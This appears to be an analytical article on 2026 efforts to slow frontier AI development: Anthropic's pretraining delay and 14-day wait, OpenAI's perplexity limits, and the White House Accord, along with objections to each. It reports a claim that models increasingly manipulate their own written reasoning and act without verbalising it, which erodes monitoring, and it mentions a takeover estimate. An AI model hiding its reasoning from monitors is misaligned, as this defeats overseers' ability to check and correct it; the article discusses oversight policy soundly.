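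On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. It provides for audits but no penalties, and Gan expects it to do nothing to slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Its main advantage is that it includes Meta and xAI, which had made fewer public commitments that autumn than Anthropic or OpenAI. Outsiders can now hold both companies to a promise. Nvidia is an unusual party to any agreement about pace because it sells the chips the others use to develop AI.

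### Six weeks, and then 14 days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make the models' weights harder to steal. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the extra staff helped find and fix over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

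Six weeks is a long delay when the median model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven. If Anthropic's next model was going to lead for that long, the delay could take away nearly the whole period. The delay looks smaller compared with American labs' lead over Chinese labs, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months at most. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The delay may also turn out shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and expects to make up some of the lost time.

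Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before going public. The commentary accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the delay more credible than a blog post would, but it doesn't establish how long the delay was or whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

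According to the same commentary, Anthropic had already made a larger sacrifice by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Under Amodei's second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

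A wait of this kind sets research back only a little at first, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, two weeks with the old model produce as much as about 11.7 days with the new one, a loss of about 2.3 days of progress. A 90-day wait loses 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the losses rise to 7 and 45 days.

The rule therefore bites harder as self-improvement speeds up. Take the earlier example of two labs, one three months behind the other, whose capability doubles every week. Now suppose that both labs must wait before using a new model, and that only the newest model can build the next one:

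| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Time per doubling | Leader's advantage after three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 week | about 8,000 times |
| 14 days | 3 weeks | about 20 times |
| 60 days | 9.6 weeks | about 2.6 times |
| 90 days | 13.9 weeks | about 1.9 times |

*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article from Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait works more like the delayed neutrons that protected Fermi's team in Chicago. It lengthens the time between generations of AI, so people have a chance to react, but it doesn't reduce how much each generation improves on the last.

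The exemption for safety research is the weak point, because much research helps with both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which projects count as safety research. The company could honestly include a good deal of work that also improves capability, and it would have a reason to include more if it were in a hurry.

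### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become before people can monitor them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Altman and Greg Brockman included it in their 30 November statement.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77. Its perplexity is e⁰·⁷⁷, or about 2.2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

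OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which, and he thinks current ways of checking models will work less well by then.

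He proposes that labs agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In the 30 November statement, OpenAI wrote that the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can monitor the model. To do this, companies now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports Pachocki's view that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without putting it into words.

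A limit on perplexity wouldn't get weaker as pretraining methods improved, which is a clear advantage over the limits on training compute proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues and by Forethought. But perplexity has serious problems as the measure for a common rule.

Scores depend on how a lab divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one lab splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first model scores 0.8 per token and the second 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the document would remove this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests this in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mint's *Explained* adds that the models must be tested on the same data to be compared.

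Choosing that data would be difficult. OpenAI notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code badly because of what it trained them on, so their scores on code are a poor measure of their general ability. Companies are usually tempted to inflate their benchmark scores, but a lab that wanted to stay within a limit would be tempted to lower its score, and could do so by leaving anything that resembled the test out of its training data.

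The measure also misses everything a lab does after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, although the later model is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from teaching models to reason, which a perplexity limit would not have caught.

These faults matter less if each lab publishes its scores only to show whether it is speeding up, because outsiders could follow one company's models on one test without comparing them with other companies' models. A legal limit would need much more agreement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

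### What each measure binds

The measures of 2026 differ greatly in whom they bind and whether they affect speed at all.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI | Weeks of training and testing | Slowed OpenAI while they lasted |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR and other outside groups | Risk to trade secrets | None directly |
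| White House Accord | Six companies | Auditors, with no penalties | Staff and money for controls | None |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least six weeks, partly recoverable | Slows one model |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic | Two weeks' use of each new model for capability research | Slight for now |
| Proposed 60-to-90-day wait | Frontier labs, if Congress agrees | A government agency | Two to three months' use of each new model | Grows as AI does more of the research |
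| Proposed perplexity limits | Labs that agree to them | Undecided | Unknown, since nobody has set a limit | Stops progress at the limit until monitoring improves |

No measure in force both limits the speed of AI development and is checked by outsiders. Business Standard reports that the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York cover matters such as testing, safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but do not limit how fast models may improve.

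### Objections to slowing down

Some critics suspect the companies of using safety to protect themselves from competition. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who argues that frontier labs with large legal teams would write the rules and shut newcomers out. He adds that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it.

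The first complaint is stronger against some of the rules than others. An audit costs a small lab a larger share of its budget than it costs a big one, so compulsory audits could protect incumbents. A waiting period, however, mainly delays whoever is at the frontier and gives followers time to catch up. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. Mowshowitz supports him on both points, and a company that only wanted an easy rule for itself would be unlikely to ask for either. The complaint about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can extend a waiting period could use that power to favour one company over another.

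The usual argument against any American limit is competition from China. Suppose a 90-day rule kept American labs one generation behind in the models they use for research, and each generation made research 20 percent faster. The American labs would lose about two months of progress a year, and a six-month lead would last three years if Chinese labs kept their pace. Chinese labs might slow down too, since they gain a good deal from copying American models. Amodei would also keep strict controls on chip exports. In September, as ABC News reports, he argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. On these figures he is right for a year or two, but the losses would add up if China never joined.

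Competition law is another obstacle, because a court might see an agreement between rival labs to slow down as a deal to restrict output. Amodei therefore asked the government for exemptions that would let American companies coordinate. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company may delay its own model or publish its own scores without permission. The exemption matters for an agreement in which each lab slows down only if the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the expectation that others will slow down keeps firms out of a race when the danger is moderate.

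Going public has given Anthropic other interests to consider. The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. According to Mowshowitz, it also stated there that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors and the public got rather different messages. Securities law may also discourage openness. Mowshowitz thinks it could explain why Anthropic has not published perplexity scores, since the company was in a quiet period until 14 December and might be sued over a figure left out of the prospectus. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

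Anthropic's shares were up about 10 percent at one point on 30 November, according to Global News. The rise is weak evidence of what investors think of the delay, because they had known about it since October, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Others object to the goal itself, for opposite reasons. Ball agrees that people must stay in control of how companies build AI and supports laws to ensure this. But he fears that campaigners will come to treat any use of AI to improve AI as inherently harmful, although researchers have long worked this way, and that the economy and national security would suffer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, a wait of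 two weeks is far too short. Amodei himself recommends that everybody wait at least four times as long, which suggests that he based Anthropic's own wait on how long it could manage alone.

### What rivals have matched so far

In June, Anthropic had suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The delay in pretraining is some evidence against his view, because Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. But it kept selling better models in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. It later paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

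Google also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have trained those models before Amodei announced the delay, and a company can release a finished model while postponing the next one, as Anthropic did. The releases are therefore weaker evidence that Google isn't slowing down than critics of Amodei claim. Meta and xAI signed the Accord, and some senior Meta researchers signed the July statement, but neither company is known to have delayed a training run in response to Anthropic.

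Rivals have been more willing to match each other's disclosures, which reveal some of a company's secrets but do not put it behind in the race. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic's promise. After OpenAI published its perplexity scores, Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's method of dividing text into tokens and has access to OpenAI's test data.

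No lab has publicly matched Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's pauses came earlier and had other causes, and its statement on the day of Amodei's announcement proposed a common standard but no new pause. Rivals may still respond, since a six-week delay had hardly begun to show in anyone's releases by December. They would also need to know that the delay was real. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if both agreed, it could tell each of them when the other starts a large training run.
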